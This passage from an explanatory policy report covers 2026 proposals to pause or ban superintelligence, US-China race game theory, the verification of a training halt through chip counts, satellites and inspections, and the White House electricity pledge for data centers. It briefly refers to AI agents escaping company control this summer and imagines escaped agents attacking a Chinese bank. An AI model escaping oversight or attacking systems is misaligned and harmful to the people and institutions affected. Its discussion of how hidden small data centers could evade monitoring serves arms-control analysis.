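That last result depends on how safely companies can contain a dangerous model while they study it. Bostrom imagines researchers probing it under controlled conditions, whereas Gan assumes it remains in use. This summer's escapes are a reason to doubt that companies could contain such a model, which favors an earlier pause.

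### The jump when a pause ends

Chip factories might keep running during a pause on training. Companies could keep adding computers to run existing models, then use all of those computers to train much stronger models as soon as the pause ended. AI researchers call this buildup a hardware overhang, and McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, listed it among the ways that delay could increase the danger.

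Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a company would have four times as much after a one-year pause. He also assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so development would resume about twice as fast. A sudden jump toward superintelligence would give researchers and institutions less time to react to each new model than gradual progress would. In an extreme case that Bostrom describes, a pause could last until ordinary consumer hardware could run a dangerous system, and no government could then control it.

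In Gan's scenario, the jump reduces the benefit of a pause but does not cancel it. The risk is 15% if companies resume at their old pace and 20% if they use their larger stock of chips to go faster, although the pause in the second case also starts six weeks later. This result may be too reassuring, because Gan assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how far its abilities advance and not on how fast, which leaves out much of what people fear about a jump.

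Congress could reduce the problem by lifting a pause in stages and limiting how much computing power companies may use for training at each stage. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models. Sanders's bill to stop data center construction would directly restrict the stockpile of chips, but not the better training methods that researchers could also save up.

### Who would decide what companies may build?

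Somebody would have to enforce a pause and decide when it ends, and some opponents fear that authority more than they fear AI. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies" and help China. Bostrom worries that a powerful enforcement apparatus could push society toward totalitarianism. If Congress exempted national security, the most advanced work could move into the military, where the public would know less about it.

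Under the Ban Act, a department that answers to the president would decide which advanced models the public may use, so an administration could favor companies that support it or block a model whose answers it dislikes.

Supporters reply that power over AI is already concentrated in companies that voters can't remove. Sanders says a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. Congress and the courts can at least check a federal department. That is a fair answer to anyone who trusts companies more than governments, but a federal licensor could still abuse its power. Published standards, a right to appeal and an automatic end date would reduce that risk. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already come with a hearing and a 90-day limit.

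### Why a permanent ban needs a different argument

Someone can support a pause by arguing that a year of waiting would reduce the danger enough to justify the delay. As safety improves, each further year of waiting reduces the danger less, and eventually the same reasoning supports going ahead. Supporting a permanent ban requires the stronger claim that superintelligence will never be worth the risk, or at least that Congress should have to repeal a law before anyone builds it.

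In Bostrom's simplest calculation, the case for a permanent ban depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. The calculation assumes that launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone. If success would give people 1,400 more years instead of 40, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so a permanent ban makes sense only if the risk is above 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the 40, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and a ban makes sense at any risk above 33%.

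Neither threshold accounts for future generations or for whether anyone has the right to gamble with other people's lives. A person who would refuse that gamble at 5% could reasonably support a ban, whatever the average. But McAleese points out that superintelligence might protect people from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, so never building it could leave humanity in more danger if those risks are larger than the risk from AI.

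A ban would also do less harm than a pause at first, since it would forbid something that probably doesn't exist yet. Companies could still make better coding assistants and medical models that fell short of superintelligence. The ban would do more harm later if it blocked a system that researchers had good reason to think was safe. Congress could repeal it then, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction. Bostrom replies that temporary restrictions can become permanent, because each generation of leaders may find its own reasons for delay.

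Even some of the strongest supporters of a ban may not want it to last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as favoring superintelligence after a very long delay.

### Where the two sides part

People who agree about the value of medicine and human survival can still disagree about a pause because they disagree about how likely disaster is. Castro considers the worst risks speculative, Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, and the AI Futures Project's scenario has a 75% chance of disaster. If the risk is at the low end of this range, a long pause is hard to defend without giving great weight to future generations, but at 75%, almost any pause that produces useful research is justified.

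The value of a pause also depends on how far away superintelligence is. If Irving is right that it is two to three years away, researchers could still use what they learned during a pause in 2027. If it is decades away, the same pause would delay useful products and teach researchers little about the systems that will eventually be dangerous.

The hardest disagreement to settle is how well people would use a pause. Ansari did not mention safety research in her post. Under the Ban Act, the pause would end once the new department had its staff and rules, even if no one had learned how to control a stronger model.

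## Would an American pause hand the lead to China?

If only American companies paused, Chinese companies could probably catch up within months, so a long pause by the United States alone would give up its lead. If both countries paused, they would avoid this, but each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors could probably monitor large data centers well enough, but small hidden ones would be much harder to find. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they announced no limits on development.

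### The argument for racing

At the United Nations on September 22, 2026, President Trump described AI as a race. He said that whoever wins it "wins", and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", Roll Call reported. He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control a technology he expects to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) adds that he dismissed safety advocates' warnings by comparing them to warnings about climate change.

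Someone can believe that AI might escape human control and still oppose a pause by the United States alone. If China kept going, a Chinese system could escape instead, and Americans would have less influence over how safely anyone built AI. They would also face a rival with better cyberweapons and a faster-growing economy.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula, in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

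security = m₁ − ψm₂

ψ is a positive number that measures how hostile the two countries are. If the first country pauses, m₁ stops growing while m₂ keeps rising, so the first country's security falls. Both countries therefore cut safety to the minimum, even though both would be better off with more of it. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that harms both sides, and preventing one is the main reason people want a pause.

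### When is racing the best choice?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Future of Life Institute staff helped write, models two countries that can either race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause.

In a simplified version, the result depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose the countries are equally capable, and that winning without a catastrophe is worth 1 and losing without one is worth 0. If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning later. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If one or both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, and each country loses the amount in the column heading if one occurs.

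| What they do | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | US 0.50, China 0.50 | US 0.50, China 0.50 |
| Only the US races | US 0.70, China −0.15 | US 0.10, China −0.75 |
| Only China races | US −0.15, China 0.70 | US −0.75, China 0.10 |
| Both race | US 0.28, China 0.28 | US −0.33, China −0.33 |

When a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the United States does better by racing, whether or not China races. The same is true for China, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and each gets a payoff of 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if neither raced.

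When the harm from a catastrophe is set at 5, the United States does best to pause if China pauses, because racing would reduce its payoff from 0.50 to 0.10. But if China races, the United States loses less by racing too. Both countries could therefore keep pausing or keep racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

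In this simplified game, a mutual pause is stable when:

p(1 + C) > W/2

The risk of catastrophe is p, C is how bad the catastrophe would be, and W is how much better winning is than losing. If p is 15% and W is 1, C has to be above 2.33. If the loser would share many of the benefits, so that W is only 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.67.

The table also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer independently had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 28%. At that risk, with a catastrophe counted as a loss of 5, the United States would do better to pause even if China raced.

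Trump and Sanders could therefore agree on the logic and still disagree about what to do, because they differ on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. Leaders act on what they believe about the risk, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks small. In its model, countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a different game, in which two cautious players do better than two reckless ones only if the risk can build up to more than about 13%. AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are lower, at 5 to 10%.

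Inspections can make a pause stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country that catches the other cheating can rejoin the race on equal terms. A cheater who is caught then gets 0.28 instead of 0.70, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 47%. Imperfect inspections could therefore deter a government that mainly fears losing, but inspections would have to be much better if a single secret project could cause a catastrophe.

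*Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses another alternative to racing, in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. This would not require a treaty, but each country would still have to find the other's projects, and sabotage could start a war.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Published estimates of the American lead are smaller than Trump's "by a lot" suggests. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused alone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long international halt. A year later, the best Chinese models were still some months behind. The true gap could be larger, since the leading American companies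 have stronger unreleased models.

A six-month pause, like the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, could use up most of that lead. The Ban Act's pause could last much longer. But Chinese companies would find it harder to overtake American ones than to catch up. Once they reached the frontier, they would have no stronger American models to learn from, and they would probably have far fewer chips to experiment with.

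*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of them, about 5.5%, to China. China's true share may be higher, because hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, but smuggling has weakened the controls. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. The low figure would make smuggling a minor problem, but the high figure is almost as many chips as Epoch AI attributed to all of China.

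Congress could pause training and still keep the export controls, so an American pause need not give China more chips. But a pause would give Chinese chipmakers more time to improve, and the controls would matter less the longer it lasted.

### What has China said about limits?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that China would not pause is plausible, but neither government is known to have proposed a mutual pause to the other. Chinese officials have agreed to discuss the risks of AI but have not publicly offered to stop training stronger models.

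Some Chinese companies are openly pursuing superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute cited this as evidence that a halt by one country would only help its rival.

Some prominent Chinese scientists want governments to be able to stop AI development. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue co-wrote the 2024 warning in *Science* with Hinton, Bengio and others. The three do not speak for the Chinese government, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the idea as purely Western.

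### What Trump and Xi agreed

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026, right after Trump's speech. Officials had already held a first conversation about AI as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

During the visit the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold another exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported that their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text called them an AI dialogue. The two texts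 probably mean the same thing, since the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But a warning would come after the escape, and the agreement doesn't restrict what either country may build.

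Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the November talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

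Trump's speech doesn't necessarily conflict with his agreement with Xi. He rejected international control of AI, but not direct talks with China. A deal between the two countries may therefore be more realistic under Trump than a new global regulator.

### Calls for a wider agreement

Supporters of limits mostly answer the argument that a pause would hand China the lead by proposing an agreement with China. The Ban Act includes a duty to seek international agreements, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence.

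Representative Ro Khanna of California, the top Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a more modest request, saying the United States urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such a deal would be easier to accept than a pause because companies in both countries could keep developing stronger models. It would also give inspectors experience that a stricter agreement would need.

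Technology executives also urged the United Nations to act that week, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and called for an international system to manage them.

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

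The G20 is a sensible place to negotiate because it includes both the United States and China. It also includes some of the countries most likely to catch up if those two paused. Scher and colleagues thought a pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years before another country's developers reached the frontier. But Burnham's outline contains no pause or limit on training, and Trump may see the compact as another globalist scheme.

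### Counting the chips

MIRI's draft treaty is among the most detailed proposals for verifying a halt. It would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Ban Act's compute threshold. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

Each country would first have 120 days to list every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a site where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

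New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data center.

Counting would miss many chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company, but sales records often show who bought a chip but not where it is now. If China restricted inspectors' access, they could also miss chips made in Chinese factories.

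*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States could practice verification on the chips it exports. For example, an exporter could ask a foreign customer to return particular chips at short notice. A customer who had secretly resold them would struggle to comply.

### Finding and watching data centers

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellites can reliably find those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Below that size, a data center starts to look like an ordinary building.

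How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. The table below extends Scher and colleagues' estimates of training time to the thresholds in the two American bills:

| H100s in a hidden data center | Time to reach 10²⁴ (MIRI draft) | Time to reach 10²⁵ (Ban Act) | Time to reach 10²⁶ (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
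| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |

Satellites would probably find any site able to perform 10²⁶ operations in four months. But a site with 100 chips, far too small for satellites to spot, could exceed MIRI's limit in the same time. A stricter treaty would prevent more of the dangerous training but be harder to verify.

This problem also grows every year as training becomes more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory conclude that finding hidden data centers would be the first part of an agreement to fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies another danger, that developers might learn to train one model across many small sites. Both problems are reasons to negotiate sooner.

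### Inspections and informants

Inspectors would check what the chips at declared sites were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work a company had reported to see if they got the same result. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let a company run existing models but make large-scale training difficult.

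*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections ready to use, but warns that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. They would also miss any site that nobody had declared or suspected. Governments might resist them because inspectors could steal trade or military secrets.

The MIRI draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites per year in each country, with access within 24 hours. A serious weakness is that the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. China could therefore apparently block inspections of its own sites, as could the United States. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would not reveal what was inside the site.

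People who work on a secret project may be the best source of information about it. The draft would let informants report violations anonymously and would offer them and their families asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying them as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies could watch many of them.

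A small, loyal team could still keep a project secret, especially in a country that treats informing as treason. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

Secret research on better methods would be even harder to detect than secret training. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two well-known models, which found that about half of them took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could find every group of chips that small. Inspectors could at least check the code at large, declared sites for unfamiliar techniques, which might be a sign of secret research elsewhere.

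### Why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material

The closest precedent is the inspection system under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, much as a frontier model requires advanced chips. Few places can produce these materials or chips, so inspectors can concentrate on them.

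The comparison fails in several ways. The computation needed for a given AI capability has fallen by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like that. Inspectors can find traces of uranium by testing dust and soil, but a chip that trained an illegal model looks like any other. A thief can also steal a finished model by copying it, which is impossible with a bomb.

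An AI treaty would also be harder politically, because it would have to open the most valuable American and Chinese facilities to inspection from the start. The nuclear treaty lets the United States, China and three other countries keep their weapons, and its inspectors mostly check everyone else.

The nuclear treaty has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea joined and then withdrew. The world has survived those failures so far, but MIRI's researchers believe it would not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence.

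## What does the White House electricity pledge require?

Companies that sign the White House's Ratepayer Pledge promise to pay for all the electricity and grid equipment their data centers need, so that other customers' bills don't rise. Seven technology companies signed it on March 4, 2026, and more than 200 utilities, developers and states joined in July. The pledge is voluntary, and no agency can fine a company for breaking it. In September the House voted 417 to 3 to make states consider similar rules, but the bill stalled in the Senate because most Democrats wanted a mandatory version.

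### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A 100-megawatt data center uses roughly as much electricity as 80,000 homes. To serve it, a utility may have to build power plants, transmission lines and substations. State regulators usually let the utility recover the cost through its rates, which ordinarily spread it over all customers, including families who did not need the new equipment. *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for billions of dollars of transmission equipment needed only to connect enormous data centers.

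A data center can also raise bills through capacity prices. Some grid operators hold auctions in which they pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. One is PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, mostly in the mid-Atlantic. All customers in a PJM zone pay the same capacity price, so a data center that pushes up the price raises everyone's costs. PJM buys capacity in advance, so a forecast of new data centers can raise bills before the data centers exist.

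PJM's main capacity price rose 833% between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years, partly because of such forecasts, and another 22% the following year, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. (Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centers.) The first increase raised the price from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt per day. For a household that needs 3 kilowatts at peak demand, the yearly cost of capacity would have risen from about $32 to about $296 if its utility passed on the full price.

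Data centers have not raised bills this much everywhere. Power Magazine describes an analysis for the utilities' trade group that found average residential rates roughly kept pace with inflation over five years. Wildfire costs drove some of the largest increases, which were in California. Even within PJM, customers of Dominion Energy, which owns power plants, saw little change in their bills. The trade group has an interest in this conclusion, but its analysis treated PJM as an exception.

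The effect may spread as data centers grow. They used about 4 to 5% of American electricity in 2024, and the research institute EPRI expects them to use 9 to 17% by 2030. In its middle scenario, the share passes 20% in seven more states, including Arizona. The consulting firm ICF estimates that higher demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40% by 2030 (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*).

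### Who pays for an upgrade?

Suppose a utility spends $300 million on a substation and power lines for one data center. Ignoring interest and profit, it recovers $15 million a year for 20 years. Its other customers are 500,000 households, and it expects the data center to use 40% of its electricity.

Under ordinary rates, everyone pays in proportion to the electricity they use. Under the alternative, the data center signs a contract to pay for the whole upgrade whether or not it uses the power. The totals over 20 years would be:

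| What the data center does | Ordinary rates: households pay | Ordinary rates: data center pays | Contract: households pay | Contract: data center pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses as much power as expected | $180 million | $120 million | $0 | $300 million |
| Uses half as much | $225 million | $75 million | $0 | $300 million |
| Closes after five years | $270 million | $30 million | $0 | $300 million |

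Under ordinary rates, each household would pay $18 a year if the data center met expectations. If it closed after five years, each would pay $30 a year for the remaining 15.

The contract protects households only if the data center's owner can pay. If the owner went bankrupt after five years, it would still owe $225 million, so a careful utility would ask for collateral before building anything. The contract also would not protect households from a higher capacity price, because a regional auction sets that price.

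A data center can also lower other people's bills. If it pays for the upgrade it needs and contributes to the cost of the existing grid, the utility has less to collect from everyone else.

### The five commitments

The text of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments:

1. **Power supply.** Companies build, bring or buy new generation to meet their needs and pay its full cost. Where possible, they also add capacity for the public.
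2. **Grid upgrades.** They pay for all the new power delivery equipment that their data centers require.
3. **Payment regardless of use.** They negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them even if they don't use it.
4. **Local jobs.** They hire from the communities where they build and set up training programs.
5. **Emergencies.** They coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available during shortages.

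A company that kept the second and third commitments would be like the data center with a contract in the example. The first commitment matters most for capacity prices, because new power plants can offset new demand. But a plant can take years to build, and prices can rise in the meantime.

The text also doesn't define new generation. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, a company could arguably count an existing contract with a plant already under construction. If that plant would have served other customers anyway, the company would have kept its promise without adding any supply.

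The first seven signers were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Anthropic was absent from the signing, but three weeks earlier it had publicly promised to cover price increases caused by its demand where new supply was not yet running, which the Ratepayer Pledge does not explicitly require. Anthropic acknowledged it was still working out how to do this for data centers it leases.

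### What the proclamation does in law

Trump issued Proclamation 11014 on the day of the signing. Its introduction says the companies guarantee that their data centers will not increase household electricity costs, but the operative part, printed in the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), has only two clauses. One declares that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States", and the other records that seven companies accepted the terms.

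The proclamation sets no duties, deadlines or penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. Power Magazine reported that the White House did not announce independent audits or a method for deciding whether a company had paid enough. A signer that let a utility pass the signer's costs to households would break a public promise but not the law.

State utility commissions could make the promises binding, because they approve the rates utilities charge. Perkins Coie expects regulators to treat the pledge as a benchmark, even for companies that haven't signed it. Federal regulators have a similar role for transmission lines between regions.

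### The July expansion

On July 23, 2026, Trump announced an expansion of the pledge at Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) headquarters. The new signers included utilities, data center developers, governors and state legislators. EPA (2026) said the expansion extended the obligations to everyone whose decisions determine what a family pays each month.

The pledge now covers 80% of all power delivered to American homes and businesses and protects 263 million people when someone builds a data center nearby, according to the White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*. These figures appear to describe how many people the participating utilities and states serve. They don't show how many customers now have a binding rule that keeps data center costs off their bills.

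The governors also promised less than the companies did. Twenty-three of them, all Republicans, signed an addendum to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), agreeing to implement its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". This qualification is reasonable, since a governor may have limited influence over an independent utility commission, but it makes it hard to show that a governor has broken the promise. It would also be hard to hold a successor to it, as in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott signed and then lost his seat in November. Arizona's governor did not sign.

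### Has it lowered anyone's bill?

The White House says the pledge is "already delivering real relief" and lists results in seven states. In Indiana, one utility's customers are supposed to gain at least $1.4 billion over 15 years from its deals with Google's parent company and Amazon. Southern Company will keep its base rates in Georgia unchanged through 2029, and the White House puts the savings at more than $100 a year for a typical household. In Texas, the developer Crusoe is powering a 900-megawatt site with its own gas generators and batteries.

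Most of the savings are projections, and not all of them can be credited to the pledge. By early March, Indiana's regulators had already approved a deal with Amazon that was expected to save customers about $1 billion, most of the $1.4 billion now claimed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been negotiating such deals before they signed the pledge. By November 2025, a database listed 66 sets of special rates and service rules for very large customers in 34 states, and regulators had approved 36 of the 66.

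The pledge may still have encouraged companies to accept better terms, or utilities to ask for them. Measuring this effect would require comparing the new contracts with what the same companies would have signed without the pledge, and no known study has done so. Boak reported in July that it was unclear whether consumers would see genuine savings.

### Can anyone enforce it?

After Duke Energy, North Carolina's largest electric utility, joined the pledge in July, Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson immediately asked it to make the same promise to the state's utilities commission. Jackson said that "a promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina". He and Stein wanted a rate that would legally require data centers to pay all their costs (McLaughlin 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy*).

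Duke replied that it agreed with the principle and already had plans to protect customers through long-term commitments and financial guarantees. One of its two North Carolina utilities had also just reached a proposed settlement that would raise residential rates by about 9.5% over two years, according to Jackson's office. Duke put the average increase across all types of customers at 3.7% a year. Data centers are only one reason for Duke's spending, so the increase doesn't prove that Duke broke its promise. The settlement, which still needed the commission's approval in July, would also require Duke to take part in a fast process to set new rates for data centers.

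Jacobs, an energy analyst at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in October that the protections adopted so far were "half-measures". He estimated that meeting new demand was adding as much as $9 billion a year to electricity bills in the PJM region. He also noted that utilities profit from building for data centers, which gives them a reason to welcome the growth even if other customers pay for some of it.

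Consumer advocates in the PJM region have focused more on changing the grid operator's rules. Chilsen (2026), of the Illinois consumer group Citizens Utility Board, says data centers cost customers $29.4 billion in recent capacity auctions. In August he cautiously welcomed a PJM proposal for new customers using at least 50 megawatts. From June 2027, PJM could cut their power during heat waves and cold snaps if they had not arranged their own supply. It would also stop buying capacity for them in the auctions, so their demand would no longer raise the price for everyone else. Federal regulators still had to approve the plan, and states would have to carry out much of it.

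PJM would pay data centers for these power cuts and let states decide which customers bear the cost. But it noted in its filing that the companies could turn down the money, and that the Ratepayer Pledge obliges them to. A voluntary promise like this can be useful because regulators can quote it when a company asks for payment. The company could still take the money unless a regulator turned the promise into a rule.

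### The administration's reply

The White House presents the pledge as a way to protect consumers without slowing the industry. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said Trump was making sure that Americans never foot the bill "so private companies can benefit". A statement in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) predicts that prices will fall as companies pay for grid upgrades and sell their spare power. It says the right approach to data centers is "not to stop progress altogether".

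Trump has also suggested that faster permits will help companies keep their promises. That is a reasonable answer to the shortage of power plants, but not to the possibility that a company refuses to pay. The administration's best answer to that is probably the July expansion, because it brought in utilities and state officials who have some power to put the commitments into contracts and rules. Critics could fairly respond by quoting Trump, who has described the pledge as "PR help".

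### The bill that passed the House

The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) would turn part of the pledge into a federal standard that states must consider. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, sponsored it with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52 to 0 in July, and the House passed it on September 16. Ansari did not vote against it; only the Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez did, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

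The committee's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), applies to new contracts for data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site. Under the standard, a utility would charge such a customer the full extra cost of any power plant, transmission line or other upgrade needed to serve it, even if the customer left early. The utility would also have to get financial guarantees or payments before starting construction. These rules closely match the contract in the example above, and the guarantees would reduce the danger from a bankruptcy.

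But states would only have to consider the standard, not adopt it. They would have one year to start and two years to finish. States that had already considered a comparable rule would not have to do so again. The standard also might have little effect on PJM's capacity prices, because an auction sets those prices, not the cost of a utility's upgrades.

Supporters called the bill a "modest first start", according to ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026). Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" a change already underway in the states. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supported the principle but called for the same rule for every large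 customer. An earlier draft would have covered other large users, and groups such as the American Iron and Steel Institute dropped their opposition after the committee narrowed the bill to data centers.

### Why the Senate stopped it

On September 17, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio tried to pass the bill without a vote, which required every senator's consent. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, objected because the standard would be voluntary. He offered his own bill, which would make data centers and other very large customers pay for the grid infrastructure they need, but a Republican blocked it, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

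On September 30 a Senate motion to take up the House bill failed 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted in favor: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Schumer called the bill "toothless", while Majority Leader John Thune accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win before the election, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

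Both leaders had a point. The bill could not have forced any state to protect its customers, but it would not have stopped Congress from passing a stronger law later, and it might have prompted some states to act. It will lapse in January unless the Senate takes it up again. Husted and Evans both lost their seats in November, and Schumer's plan to protect consumers from data center costs will probably start from a mandatory version of the bill.

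### Who pays for power, and what AI may do

The pledge addresses some of what Ansari asked about in 2025, when she was worried about the strain data centers put on Arizona's grid. She also asked about water, which none of the five commitments mentions.

Keeping the pledge would meet none of the three demands Ansari made in November. The pledge sets no limit on what AI may do, so it is neither a pause nor a ban. A company could pay for all the power plants and transmission lines it needed and still use the electricity to train a model that nobody could control. The pledge isn't regulation either, because signing is voluntary and breaking it carries no penalty. Even a mandatory version would regulate only who pays for electricity. The Accord, which companies signed in September, is a separate set of promises.

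The pledge could make a pause harder to achieve. Husted warned the Senate that if people blamed data centers for higher bills, communities would reject them, construction would slow and China would gain ground. If he was right, a pledge that kept bills down would help companies build the data centers they need to train stronger models.

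## Which rules already bind developers of the most powerful AI?

California's SB 53 is the main American law written for developers of the most powerful AI, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither lets a state block a model. At the federal level, developers have mostly made voluntary promises, including the Accord. The main exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days.

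Ordinary law applies to these companies too. People can sue a developer whose product injures them, and a company that misleads its customers breaks consumer protection law. But those laws are mostly enforced after something has gone wrong, and nobody wrote them with AI agents in mind.

### Early government access to new models

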